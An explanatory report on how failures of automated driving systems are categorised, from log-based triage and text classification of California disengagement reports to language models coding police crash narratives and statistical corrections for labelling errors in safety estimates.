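*Legal fault* is a judgement about who broke the rules. If a pedestrian crosses against a red light and the ADS detects them late, the police may blame the pedestrian while the developer records a perception failure. Official crash data often record something close to fault. *From Narratives to Probabilistic Reasoning* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that on Michigan's crash form, the investigating officer enters the single action most responsible for the crash, and that analysts use this entry as a proxy for liability.

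A category is also less specific than a root cause. A failure labeled "perception" could come from a broken camera or from training data with too few pedestrians at night. The broken camera is a *fault*, while the thin training data leads to an *insufficiency*, meaning that the system worked as built but wasn't good enough for the situation. Of more than 2,500 disengagements in California in 2021, Fu and colleagues attributed 69% to insufficiencies and 14% to faults, according to a summary by Khan and colleagues.

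### One failure, several causes

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from between parked vans, 30 metres ahead of a vehicle travelling at 12 metres per second (43 km/h). The perception system detects the pedestrian a second late. The prediction system then forecasts that the pedestrian will stop at the edge of the lane, and takes another second to correct the forecast. By then only 6 metres remain, and the vehicle needs 12 metres to stop if it brakes at 6 metres per second squared.

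The table shows what would have happened if one component had done better and the others had behaved as before.

| Change | Distance left when braking starts | Distance needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 m | 12 m | collision |
| Perception detects the pedestrian at once | 18 m | 12 m | stops in time |
| Prediction is right at once | 18 m | 12 m | stops in time |
| Planning had slowed to 8 m/s beside the vans | 14 m | 5.3 m | stops in time |

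Changing perception, prediction or planning alone prevents the collision, so all three contributed to it. A scheme that records only one cause needs a rule for choosing it. Recording the first error gives "perception", while recording the last wrong output before the vehicle braked gives "prediction". Either rule can produce consistent labels, but the first would hide the weak prediction from the engineers who could improve it.

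Ordinary crashes often have more than one cause. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (Song, Chitturi and Noyce, 2021) cites a 1979 investigation of 2,000 crashes, half of which had more than one causal factor. Official forms show little of this. Chen and colleagues found that officers had recorded a hazardous action by both drivers in only 0.26% of 582,307 two-vehicle crashes in Michigan. Causal factors include more than drivers' actions, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that officers usually blame only one driver.

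Single labels also limit a classifier's measured accuracy. If two categories are equally defensible for 30% of failures and reviewers pick one at random, even a classifier that always gives a defensible answer will match only about 85% of the reference labels. Failure categories can instead overlap, as scenario labels can, if each component gets a separate yes-or-no question. The pedestrian case then counts under perception, prediction and planning.

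### Sorting failures from vehicle logs

*Machine Learning for Triaging Failures in Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhou, 2018) is a patent that describes a way to triage failures using drive logs. Uber applied for it in March 2017, while developing its own ADS. Human reviewers first go through the logs of past drives and label each failure by type. A failure might be a moment when the operator had to take control. A program then computes features from the log around that moment, and a random forest learns to predict the reviewers' labels from them.

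The five types are perception, prediction, motion planning, localization, and hardware and firmware. The application allows the classifier to give a failure more than one type. The features cover much of what the vehicle recorded about itself:

| Subject | Examples of features |
|---|---|
| Position and map | whether the vehicle's estimated position and its map were valid |
| Motion | speed and acceleration around the failure, wheel angle, brake torque, rolling backwards |
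| Planning | total cost of the motion plan, the source of its largest cost, the reason for a stop |
| Nearby objects | number of spurious points, distance to the nearest untrustworthy object, whether the vehicle tracked by cruise control changed or disappeared |
| Conditions | weather, temperature, time of day, wipers, headlights |

The planner assigns a cost to each possible path and favors lower-cost ones, so an unusual cost can point to a planning problem. An invalid position points just as directly to localization. A late detection is harder to recognize, because the log records when perception first reported the pedestrian but not when the pedestrian first came into view. A reviewer can see that in the video, but the forest has only indirect signs, such as a tracked vehicle that disappears.

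The features for weather and time of day describe triggering conditions. They may well help, since perception probably fails more often in rain. But if most of the rainy examples in training were perception failures, the forest may label a planning error as "perception" when it happened to occur in the rain.

Zhou suggests checking a result by sending another vehicle to the same place, or by simulating the drive, and classifying the new data. This would show whether the label is stable, but the classifier could make the same mistake each time. A stronger check would be to replay the drive with one component's output corrected, as in the table's pedestrian example, and see whether the failure disappears.

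A patent application describes a design, so it isn't evidence that Uber used this classifier or that its labels were accurate.

### Sorting disengagements from written reports

Outside researchers rarely have a company's logs, so most published work uses written reports from California. From 2014, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies to report disengagements during road tests. The form had a free-text field for the cause but no list of categories. Volkswagen wrote "Planner not ready" in a 2015 report, and Waymo wrote "Disengage for a software discrepancy" in a 2017 report.

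Banerjee and colleagues (2018) used an early automatic method to sort 5,328 disengagement reports. *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline* (Zhang, Yang and Zhou, 2021) describes it as keyword matching and voting. In such a method, each listed phrase found in a report counts as a vote for its category, so "planner" might count towards planning, and the report is assigned to the category with the most votes. Banerjee and colleagues concluded that perception, decision and control problems in the machine-learning systems were the main causes of disengagements. Zhang and colleagues object that keyword matching can leave many reports in the "unknown" category, because a description without a listed keyword gets no votes.

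Zhang and colleagues replaced the keywords with ELECTRA, a neural language model trained on Wikipedia and books. They trained it further on general sentences about causes and effects, and then on disengagement reports. Three student workers had marked each word in the reports as part of a cause, an effect, both or neither. In "the planner braked late because perception missed the pedestrian, so the driver took over", the late braking is both an effect of the missed detection and a cause of the takeover. The "both" label can preserve this chain of causes, which a single category would lose.

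The workers also sorted the causes into nine categories. Five covered the ADS, and the other four covered its test driver, other drivers and vehicles, the environment, and anything else. In 14,282 reports from 2014 to 2020, errors in perception, localization and mapping, planning, or control accounted for more than 75% of disengagements. Test drivers initiated more than 80% of the disengagements.

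A quality score based on agreement between the workers was above 0.9 for every kind of word label. This is good evidence that the workers read the sentences consistently, but not that the companies described the causes correctly. In one published example, the company attributed a disengagement to a "planning discrepancy" and the label is "planning", so the model has recovered the company's own diagnosis.

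The choice of reports also affected the results. Zhang and colleagues excluded Apple's and Uber's repetitive reports, along with descriptions shorter than five words, to reduce noise. The length rule removes "Planner not ready" even though it names the component. Boggs and colleagues had similarly excluded about 147,000 of 159,840 disengagements because two companies described every human takeover in the same way. Neither study's percentages therefore cover all reported disengagements.

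### Clusters of repeated sentences

*Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (Ward, 2024) used no labelled examples. The 6,584 reports for 2023 contained only 312 different descriptions. Ward applied a topic model, which identifies words that tend to occur together and describes each text as a mixture of topics. Ward used ten topics, so each description became a list of ten proportions. The k-means algorithm then grouped descriptions with similar proportions.

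The number of groups came from the silhouette score. For one description, if a is the average distance to others in its own cluster and b is the average distance to those in the nearest other cluster, the score is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

A score near 1 means that a description fits its cluster well. The average score was highest with eight clusters, and Ward looked at the most common words in each one before naming it.

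Ward named one cluster "Adverse Condition System Failures", partly because "weather" was a common word in it. But a standard sentence in the reports contains the phrase "Non-inclement weather, dry roads", and Ward's program removed "non-inclement" before the analysis and kept "weather". Ward may therefore have taken reports of good weather as evidence of bad weather. Khan and colleagues, who read the descriptions from 2022 and 2023 themselves, left weather out of their categories because no description clearly gave it as a cause.

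The largest cluster, "Safety Protocol Deviations", held 3,566 reports, more than half of the total. Ward divided it further and attributed 1,926 of its disengagements to incorrect predictions that led to a poor motion plan. A "hybrid" category held descriptions with several causes, and six of its eight combinations included a problem with the motion plan. Ward concluded that errors in one component often spread to planning, which is plausible because planning depends on the other components' output.

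Nearly all of the 1,926 prediction failures in Ward's largest cluster could have come from Apple. According to Khan and colleagues, Apple submitted 3,194 reports in 2023, and 60% of them, or about 1,916, concerned prediction. The figure of 1,926 may therefore reflect one company's wording more than the industry as a whole.

### What a classifier can recover from boilerplate

Khan and colleagues analysed 14,778 reports from 2022 and 2023 and found 542 distinct descriptions, or about 4%. Apple submitted 73% of the reports in 2022 and 49% in 2023. Its 3,194 reports for 2023 appear to contain about nine distinct descriptions. Bosch, which first reported in 2023, supplied 137 of that year's 304 distinct descriptions but about 5% of the reports.

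The researchers categorized every distinct description by hand. Prediction was the largest category over the two years, with 24% of reports, followed by planning with 21%, and system and perception with 17% each. The ranking depends heavily on whether one counts reports or distinct descriptions. In 2023, prediction accounted for 30% of reports but only 11% of distinct descriptions, while control accounted for 17% of reports and 28% of distinct descriptions because Bosch mostly described control problems.

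The shares also changed abruptly between 2022 and 2023, when planning fell from 32% to 8% of Apple's reports and prediction rose from 25% to 60%. Apple may have improved its planner, changed where it tested or changed its standard phrases. Khan and colleagues noticed that companies gave their test drivers different prompts for describing disengagements in the two years, so a trend in the categories isn't reliable evidence that the vehicles changed.

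The researchers then tested whether classifiers that learned from the 2022 descriptions could reproduce the researchers' own labels for 2023. Two of the classifiers were language models, Gemini Pro and the much smaller phi-2. For each 2023 description, a search program gave them the 2022 descriptions closest in meaning, with their categories, as examples. The researchers also tried fine-tuning phi-2, which means adjusting the model's weights. They tested two older methods as well, naive Bayes and a support vector machine, which use features extracted from the text.

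| Classifier | Accuracy over all 2023 reports | Accuracy over distinct descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro, 80 examples | 95% | 78% |
| Gemini Pro, 40 examples | 95% | 74% |
| phi-2, 40 examples | 79% | 60% |
| phi-2, best fine-tuned version | 76% | 43% |
| Support vector machine | 53% | 49% |
| Naive Bayes | 35% | 34% |

The middle column counts a repeated sentence once for every report that contains it, so a classifier that gets Apple's few standard sentences right classifies almost half of the reports correctly. The last column better indicates how the classifier would handle a new description. The difference is clearest for fine-tuned phi-2, which scores 76% in one column and 43% in the other.

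Gemini Pro's errors were also concentrated in the rarer descriptions. With 80 examples, it mislabelled about 67 of the 304 distinct descriptions. These covered about 330 reports, or five each, compared with about 26 each for the descriptions it labelled correctly. Companies probably wrote the rare descriptions for particular events, so these are likely to contain the most information about what went wrong.

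A classifier can recover at most which standard sentence the company chose. If Apple uses one phrase for every wrong prediction, no language model can determine from that phrase whether the vehicle misjudged a cyclist or a truck, or whether perception detected the object late. Sorting standard sentences doesn't require a classifier either. A person could label all 304 in about five hours, at one minute each, and a lookup table could then categorize every report. A language model is more useful when descriptions are numerous and varied.

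Some of the disagreement between Gemini Pro and the researchers may come from the categories themselves. Both language models confused planning and prediction with control and with other road users' behaviour. Khan and colleagues suggest that people labelled such cases inconsistently or that the categories overlap too much. Their list supports the second explanation, since "lane detection issue" appears under both localization and perception.

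### California has ended disengagement reporting

The California DMV (2026) released the most recent annual disengagement reports in February. They cover more than 9 million test miles from December 2024 to November 2025. On 28 April the department adopted new rules, which it announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies now report system failures, immobilized vehicles, and hard braking. Under instructions from the California DMV (2026), monthly reporting began on 26 August, and the first quarterly reports were due by 30 September.

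The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the department dropped disengagement reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The old rule, *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 13 § 227.50*, covered only detected technology failures and takeovers required for safety, but the statement describes it as covering every deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones.

Companies interpret this definition differently. Khan and colleagues note that Waymo simulated what would have happened without a takeover and left out cases that would have ended harmlessly, while many test drivers elsewhere took over whenever they had doubts. Two companies with equally good vehicles could therefore report very different numbers and causes.

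Under the new rules, a system failure is a malfunction or degradation that prevents the ADS from reliably doing its part of the driving, and companies report it when a test driver takes over as a result. This definition should exclude many precautionary takeovers, but it may also exclude useful cases. If every component worked as designed but the ADS mispredicted a pedestrian's movement, a company could argue that nothing had malfunctioned. Since insufficiencies outnumbered faults by about five to one in the 2021 reports, a narrow reading of the definition would remove most of the disengagements that researchers used to study.

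The change also means a classifier trained on the old descriptions may not work on the new reports. Khan and colleagues proposed their list of 38 specific causes as a template for consistent reporting. If companies chose from a fixed list, researchers would no longer need a text classifier to predict the category, although somebody would still have to check the companies' choices.

### Language models and police crash narratives

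Police officers describe crashes in their own words, so their narratives vary more than the disengagement reports. Two studies from 2026 tested how well language models sort these narratives into categories. Both concern road crashes in general, not crashes of automated vehicles, so their results are only indirect evidence about ADS failures.

*Benchmarking Frontier Large Language Models Against Official Crash Database Coding* (Bharati, Khatri and Bharati, 2026) tested six large language models on narratives of 4,194 fatal crashes in Arkansas. The models had to fill in six fields, such as the manner of collision and the light conditions, and could answer "unknown". The researchers compared the answers with the official database and with two simple methods, one that always chose the most common value and one that followed a short list of keyword rules.

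| Method | Agreement with official coding | Cohen's kappa | Share of fields answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common value | 77% | 0.00 | 100% |
| Keyword rules | 57% | 0.26 | 67% |
| GPT-5.5 (High), the best model | 39% | 0.28 | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, the weakest model | 23% | 0.10 | 25% |

The models score poorly here mainly because an "unknown" answer counted as a disagreement in almost every case. Their specific answers matched the official ones 88% to 95% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was the most cautious of the accurate models. It gave answers for 29% of the fields, and 95% of those matched.

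Results differed more between fields than between models. In 98% of crashes, the best model matched the database on whether a pedestrian or cyclist was involved, and in 79% it matched on the manner of collision. For light conditions, no model matched the database in more than 1% of crashes, because the models almost always output "unknown". The narratives average 35 words, and officers have little reason to repeat light conditions there after ticking a box for them on the form.

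The test may also understate what the models can do. Bharati and colleagues uploaded a year's narratives at once, around 500 on average, through ordinary web interfaces and ran each file only once. A team could instead submit narratives one at a time and check whether repeated runs agree. Still, the keyword rules did about as well as the best model on kappa, so anyone who proposes a language model for this work should compare it with a method as simple as those rules.

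### Accuracy and calibration against human readers

*Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (Rafe and Das, 2026) tested Jev, a model released in September 2026 that returns a probability for each of a fixed set of answers and writes no text. Jev coded 195,857 Texas narratives by answering questions such as whether a driver had fallen asleep or a vehicle had a defect. For comparison, people who couldn't see Jev's answers made 2,416 usable judgements of what the narratives stated, and two general language models answered the same questions.

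| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.902 | 0.915 | 0.908 | 0.023 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.959 | 0.976 | 0.967 | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.970 | 0.814 | 0.885 | 0.003 |

A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often it is right. Among narratives to which it gives a 30% probability of driver fatigue, about 30% should mention fatigue. The calibration error is the average gap between the stated probability and the true share. Jev's error of 0.023 is large here because the answer was "yes" in only 2.7% of cases. Its average probability was 4.8%, so adding up its probabilities would overstate the number of "yes" cases by about 80%.

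Claude Fable 5.1 gave the most accurate answers but had the largest calibration error, while GPT-5.6 Sol missed more cases but gave the most trustworthy probabilities. A team that wants a list of failures to investigate would therefore prefer Claude Fable 5.1. A team that wants to add up probabilities would prefer GPT-5.6 Sol, or could recalibrate Claude Fable 5.1 by fitting a curve that converts its output probabilities into better ones. Rafe and Das fitted such a curve for Jev on half of the human-labelled narratives, and it lowered the calibration error on the other half from 0.023 to 0.007.

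The averages hide large differences between questions. Jev's F1 was 0.97 for fatigue but 0.69 for vehicle defects, the question closest to an ADS failure. The defa score was low because Jev found only 54% of the defects mentioned in the narratives. The better of the two general models reached 0.99 on the same question, so the narratives did contain the information. Wrong-way driving was difficult for all three models, and the best F1 was 0.77.

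### When the model and the official record disagree

Official coding is a poor reference label for a model that is given only the narrative. Bharati and colleagues list several reasons, besides model error, why the model's label might differ from the official one. The officer may have ticked the wrong box, the narrative may lack the detail, or the two sources may define a category differently. In their study, the narrative and the official record could also belong to different crashes, because the researchers had to match them by date, time and road name.

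Rafe and Das compared Jev's answers with those of human readers and with the official record on nine questions that the Texas database also covers. Jev agreed better with the readers on every question, by a median of 0.26 in kappa. For drug use, kappa was 0.96 against the readers and 0.48 against the record. In 41% of the cases where Jev flagged a factor, the official record did not contain it. Human readers confirmed 59% of these flags and 99% of the flags that matched the record. Jev's precision would therefore be 59% against the official record but about 83% against the readers.

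The record can also contain facts that the narrative leaves out. Officers often tick the box for an unbelted occupant without mentioning seat belts in the text, so no model could find those cases from the narrative alone. Agreement between the narrative and the form can also be misleading, since the same officer may have completed both and would then repeat any mistake.

Kentucky's crash records are a more extreme example of official error. A secondary crash is a separate crash that results from an earlier one, such as a collision in the queue behind it. *Improving Crash Data Quality with Large Language Models* (Zhang and Chen, 2025) reports that only 8% to 13% of the crashes coded as secondary from 2015 to 2017 were secondary crashes. Officers had often ticked the box when one crash involved several impacts. A classifier trained on those codes would have learned to repeat the officers' mistake,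 and a correct classifier tested against them would have appeared to fail.

Zhang and Chen instead used 16,656 narratives that trained analysts had reviewed. They fine-tuned a small language model on the narratives from before 2022 and tested it on the 1,771 from 2022, where it reached an F1 of 0.90. On the same test set, Llama 3, a far larger model given no labelled examples, reached 0.86, and a logistic regression on word counts reached 0.66. For a single well-defined category, training on about 15,000 carefully checked labels can therefore help more than using a larger model.

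Michigan's data pose a different problem because the reference label is an officer's opinion about blame. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model to predict that opinion from crash details, and it matched the officer's label 80% of the time. This result shows that officers assign blame fairly predictably, but it doesn't show that the model can identify what caused a crash. A developer who trained an ADS failure classifier on such labels would mix the engineering question of what failed with the legal question of who was at fault.

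### Reports of crashes involving automated vehicles

Companies that test in California also report their collisions, and these reports contain short narratives. Song and colleagues reviewed 233 reports from before 2020 and kept the 168 in which the vehicle had been driving itself before the crash or a disengagement. From each narrative they extracted the order of events, for example that the vehicle slowed, stopped and was then hit from behind. They then grouped similar sequences with methods that geneticists use to compare DNA.

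The crashes fell into seven groups. The most typical pattern was a collision after the automated vehicle had stopped, and 62% of all the crashes were rear-end collisions. A disengagement occurred in 24% of the sequences, and 68% of the time the next event was a collision. Because the 68% figure covers only disengagements in crash reports, it doesn't measure how often disengagements in general lead to crashes. Song and colleagues cite an earlier finding that only one in 178 disengagements led to a crash, so the most common causes of disengagements may not be the most common causes of crashes.

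Other researchers have applied text analysis and clustering to similar reports. Song and colleagues describe a study by Alambeigi and colleagues that found five themes in 167 crash narratives, including sideswipes during overtaking and rear-end crashes at junctions. Das and colleagues sorted 151 crashes into six clusters, but missing information was a defining feature of three of them.

These groups are useful for choosing test scenarios, but they are closer to symptoms than to failure categories. If a human driver hits a stopped automated vehicle from behind, the ADS may have stopped correctly at a red light or braked for an object that wasn't there. Only the second case is a perception failure, but the narrative "the vehicle stopped" fits both. Waymo and Cruise submitted 94% of the 168 reports, so their habits could also shape the clusters, as Apple's did for disengagements.

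Khan and colleagues planned to classify the causes of automated vehicle crashes next, using California's collision reports and company reports to NHTSA, the federal road safety agency. Better language models would help read these reports, but they can't identify a cause that the company left out. An investigator needs the vehicle's log and video to tell a correct stop from one caused by a false detection.

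## How labelling errors change a safety estimate

Labelling errors also distort the figures that developers calculate from labels. To estimate the risk from one kind of scenario, developers multiply its exposure by its failure rate, the share of encounters that end in failure. Exposure and coverage both depend on scenario labels, and developers also use these labels to choose the recordings or test cases from which they calculate the failure rate. The same labelling error can raise one of these figures and lower another.

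### False alarms when true cases are rare

Suppose a developer has a million ten-second clips, about 2,800 hours of driving, and in 1,000 of them a pedestrian crosses the road away from a marked crossing. A classifier used to find these clips has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| No pedestrian crosses | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
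| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 flagged clips show a crossing, so precision is 8.3%. The apparent frequency of crossings is 1.089%, or 10.9 times the true 0.1%. This happens because crossings are rare, so the 1% of ordinary clips that are wrongly flagged far outnumber the 90% of crossings that are correctly flagged. If a tenth of all clips contained a crossing, the same classifier would have a precision of 91%.

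This classifier is also better than current scenario labellers. Its balanced accuracy is 94.5%, while Cao and colleagues' AutoMine led the 2026 Argoverse ranking with 77.2%, measured moment by moment.

The effect on the risk estimate depends on where the failure rate comes from. Suppose the ADS fails in 5% of crossings, or 50 times in the million clips. A developer who measures the 5% correctly on a test track and multiplies it by the apparent frequency will predict about 545 failures. Another developer counts failures in the flagged clips and finds 45 in 10,890, or 0.4%, which makes crossings look 12 times safer than they are. Multiplying this 0.4% by the apparent frequency gives 45 failures, close to the true 50, because the false alarms cancel out and only the missed crossings affect the result. The 0.4% is still wrong as a failure rate, and combining it with an exposure figure from another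 source will make the risk estimate wrong too.

False positives make coverage look higher than it is. Schallau and colleagues illustrate coverage with three yes-or-no features, one of which is a crossing pedestrian. The features allow eight classes, so a drive that shows one class covers 12.5% of them. One false pedestrian label would raise this to 25%. At a false-positive rate of 1%, 1,000 clips without pedestrians produce about ten false labels, so the class will almost certainly count as covered. A person can prevent this by confirming one real example before a class counts as covered, which at 8.3% precision takes about 12 clips, or two minutes of video. The person has to watch every flagged clip only if the class has no real examples.

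### Correcting the frequency

If the developer knows the classifier's error rates, simple algebra can undo their average effect. Let p be the true frequency, q the share of clips flagged, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. The flagged clips consist of true cases that the classifier found and non-cases that it wrongly flagged:

q = r × p + f × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (r − f)

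Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and medical researchers use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. For the crossings, it gives (0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01) = 0.00089 / 0.89 = 0.001, which is the true 0.1%.

If the developer believes that the false-positive rate is 1.1% instead of 1%, the result is (0.01089 − 0.011) / (0.9 − 0.011) = −0.00012, a frequency of −0.012%. With an assumed rate of 0.9%, the result is 0.21%, about twice the true frequency. Both assumed rates are wrong by 0.1 percentage points, which is as large as the true frequency.

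The corrected value is negative whenever the share flagged is lower than the assumed false-positive rate, as *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out for medical tests. Some analysts replace negative results with zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does in a study of AI peer review. In a safety estimate, a zero would mean that the vehicles never meet a scenario, even if they had met it 1,000 times.

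An interval reflects uncertainty about the error rates better than a single estimate does. For example, a developer who knows only that the false-positive rate lies between 0.9% and 1.1% can report that the crossing frequency is at most 0.21%. Using that upper limit doubles the estimated risk, and knowing the false-positive rate more precisely would make the increase smaller. When the error rates come from a sample, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* shows how to include their uncertainty in the result. The analysis draws new error rates and new data at random 10,000 times and recalculates the correction each time. This matters in that paper because the false-positive rate of 3.2% is based on three errors in 94 pairs, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 9%.

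Measuring the false-positive rate precisely enough for the correction takes many labels. People would have to check about 38,000 clips without crossings to measure a rate of 1% to within 0.1 percentage points, and about 1.2 million to bring the corrected frequency within 20% of the truth. They could get within the same 20% by counting the crossings in 96,000 random clips, without a classifier. For this reason, Rafe and Das (2026), in *Counting the Uncounted*, reject the correction for a whole archive in which roughly one police crash narrative in 1,000 mentions a pregnancy.

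The correction also fails when the classifier flags nothing, because no formula can recover a frequency without any detections. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated judge of AI agents that found only about a fifth of the known problem patterns and flagged nothing in one batch. Zero flags from a classifier with low recall are very weak evidence that a scenario is absent.

Comparisons between two sets of recordings are more robust. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug discovery, shows that the false alarms drop out of the difference if both sets have the same error rates:

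q₁ − q₂ = (r − f) × (p₁ − p₂)

If crossings appear in 0.1% of clips in one city and 0.2% in another, the classifier flags 1.089% and 1.178% of clips. Dividing the difference by 0.89 gives the correct 0.1 percentage points, and a small error in the estimated false-positive rate hardly changes this result. However, the ratio of the flagged rates makes crossings look only 8% more common in the second city, when they are twice as common. The method also depends on the classifier having the same error rates in both cities. If crossings were equally common in both but the false-positive rate were 0.1 percentage points higher in the second, the method would show a difference of about 0.1 percentage points.

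### Combining machine labels with a human sample

*Prediction-powered inference* estimates the total effect of the classifier's errors directly, so the developer doesn't need separate figures for recall and false positives. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with the average machine label over a large archive. They then subtract the average amount by which the machine exceeds the human label in a small random sample:

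estimate = (1/N) × Σ f(X̃ᵢ) − (1/n) × Σ (f(Xᵢ) − Yᵢ)

Here f is the machine label, 1 for a crossing and 0 otherwise, and Y is the human label. The archive has N clips and the human sample has n. Suppose people label 10,000 random clips. On average, the sample contains 10 crossings and the classifier flags about 109 clips. The classifier therefore overcounts by about 99 clips in 10,000, or 0.99 percentage points. Subtracting this from the classifier's estimate of 1.089% gives the correct rate of 0.10%.

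The 95% confidence interval extends on each side of the estimate by

1.96 × √(σ²(f − Y) / n + σ²(f) / N)

where σ² is the variance of the quantity in brackets. With a large archive, the width depends almost entirely on how much the machine and human labels differ. For a scenario in 10% of clips, the classifier in this example would reduce the variance by about 79% compared with human labels alone, so a fifth of the labels would give the same precision.

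The method makes the estimate for the rare crossings less precise. False alarms are ten times as common as crossings, so the difference between machine and human labels varies far more than the human labels do. The interval is 0.10% ± 0.20 percentage points, compared with ± 0.06 if the developer just counts the crossings in the human-labelled sample.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version of the method that multiplies every machine label by a weight λ. Any weight fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased, even if the classifier is biased. A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the classifier. The best weight for the crossings is about 0.08, which lowers the variance by only 7% compared with human labels alone. A suitable weight keeps the classifier from making the estimate less precise, but it can't make a classifier with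 so many false alarms very useful.

Prediction-powered inference requires no assumption about the classifier's accuracy, but the basic method assumes that the human-labelled sample and the archive come from the same distribution. A sample of clips that engineers found interesting would break this assumption. The method also treats clips as independent, although ten clips from one wet evening have much in common. A team can allow for this by sampling and resampling whole drives, which widens the confidence interval.

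The human labels used to correct the classifier's errors must not be ones it was trained on, because it would look more accurate on those than it is on new data. A team can set some labels aside for training, but this leaves fewer for the correction. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic, 2023) gives a method for using the labels for both purposes and reports more stable confidence intervals than with a simple split.

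The human labels also have to be right. Engineers interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) reported that annotators often label edge cases inconsistently. If annotators miss 5% of crossings, the estimate will be 5% too low, and the interval will not account for this error. A second annotator can reveal some of these errors but doubles the labelling cost.

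Researchers have applied the same idea to driving performance. *Sim2Val* (2025) pairs road measurements with simulations of the same situations to reduce the variance of the road estimate. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for pairs. It trains a neural network to predict the road result from whatever data the team has from simulations, older software versions and other cities. Only measurements from the intended deployment enter the final estimate and its correction, so a poor prediction widens the interval without biasing the result. In tests on driving and robot manipulation, the method reduced variance by up to 38.4%. At that best figure, a team would need 38% fewer road measurements for the same precision, but road testing would still be expensive.

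### Checking only the flagged clips

A team with little time will tend to watch only the clips that the classifier flagged. Watching all 10,890 takes 30 hours and leaves 900 confirmed crossings, with the false alarms removed. The team would then report a frequency of 0.09%, a tenth below the true frequency. If the classifier's recall were 30%, the team would confirm 300 crossings and report 0.03%. It couldn't tell the two situations apart, because it would know only about the crossings that the classifier found. Recall calculated from these clips would be 100% in both cases.

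In their earlier study of Texas crash narratives, Rafe and Das based their review budget on the number of flagged records people must read to reach a chosen precision. That budget is right for compiling a clean list of examples, but estimating frequency also requires searching among the unflagged records.

*Counting the Uncounted* estimates the number of crashes whose narratives mention a pregnancy. A word search flagged 6,840 of 5,018,079 narratives, and the model Jev classified 5,333 of these as mentioning a pregnancy. About 78% of the flagged narratives were true cases, which was high enough for the Rogan-Gladen correction to work well within that group. To find cases the word search had missed, Rafe and Das ran Jev on a random sample of 499,306 of the remaining narratives and had people read those it flagged or classed as borderline. The final estimate was 5,467 crashes, with a 95% interval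 from 5,306 to 5,577.

The human readers read the narratives in shuffled order and without seeing Jev's probabilities, because a reader who knows that the machine flagged a record may be more inclined to agree. They found no false positives among Jev's confirmed cases in the weighted sample, but Rafe and Das did not treat the false-positive rate as zero. They used a probability distribution that allows for errors too rare to appear in the sample. For example, with 100 correctly rejected non-cases and no false positives, this distribution gives a 95% probability that the rate is below about 1.9%.

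No one read the narratives that the word search did not flag and Jev classified as clearly negative, so the estimate would omit any pregnancy that both missed. A random sample of these narratives would allow the estimate to account for such misses, but people would have to read a great many irrelevant reports.

For the crossings, how a team chooses its clips matters more than the formula it applies afterwards. The table compares five ways to use 10,000 human labels, which cover about 28 hours of video, when the true frequency is 0.10%.

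| Method | 95% margin, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen correction, false-positive rate measured on 10,000 clips without crossings, recall known | ± 0.22 |
| Prediction-powered inference, full weight | ± 0.20 |
| Counting crossings in a random sample, no classifier | ± 0.06 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best weight | ± 0.06 |
| Random samples of 2,300 flagged and 7,700 unflagged clips | ± 0.025 |

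In the last method, the team estimates the number of crossings in each group separately and adds the two estimates. This method needs about a sixth as many labels as plain counting for the same average error. But a sample of 7,700 unflagged clips contains fewer than one missed crossing on average, and nearly half of such samples would contain none. The normal margin of error is then too narrow, and the team needs the same calculation as for miles without a crash. If the team finds no crossings in the 7,700 clips, it can be 95% confident that the classifier missed no more than about 385 in the archive. The true number is 100, but a tighter limit would require the team to review many more hours of uneventful driving.

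### When the labeller and the vehicle miss the same things

The assumption so far, that a missed crossing is as likely to end in failure as any other, is doubtful when the labels come from the vehicle's own perception. Schallau and colleagues designed their formulas for the list of objects that perception normally produces, and Ramdhan and colleagues found that the detector behind one such list sometimes missed objects close to the recording vehicle.

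Suppose that in another 1,000 real crossings, the vehicle's perception system detects the pedestrian in 950 and misses the pedestrian in 50. The ADS fails in 19 of the 950 and in 30 of the 50.

| | Crossings | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian detected | 950 | 19 | 2.0% |
| Pedestrian missed | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| All crossings | 1,000 | 49 | 4.9% |

A classifier that reads the perception output can label only the first 950. The developer therefore calculates a failure rate of 2.0%, less than half the true rate of 4.9%, even though the labels have a recall of 95% and no false alarms. More driving will narrow the confidence interval around the estimate but will not correct this error.

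Correcting the exposure doesn't fix the estimate. Dividing 950 by the recall gives the right number of crossings, 1,000, but multiplying that by the 2.0% failure rate predicts 20 failures instead of 49. If the misses were unrelated to the failures, the detected crossings would have the same failure rate as the rest. The estimate is wrong because failing to detect a pedestrian causes both the missing label and the failure.

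If the developer knows from an independent source that recall is 95%, it can at least calculate limits on the true failure rate. The rate would be 1.9% if none of the 50 missed crossings ended in failure, and 6.9% if all of them did. This interval requires no assumption about dependence, but it is too wide to show whether a new software version is better than the last.

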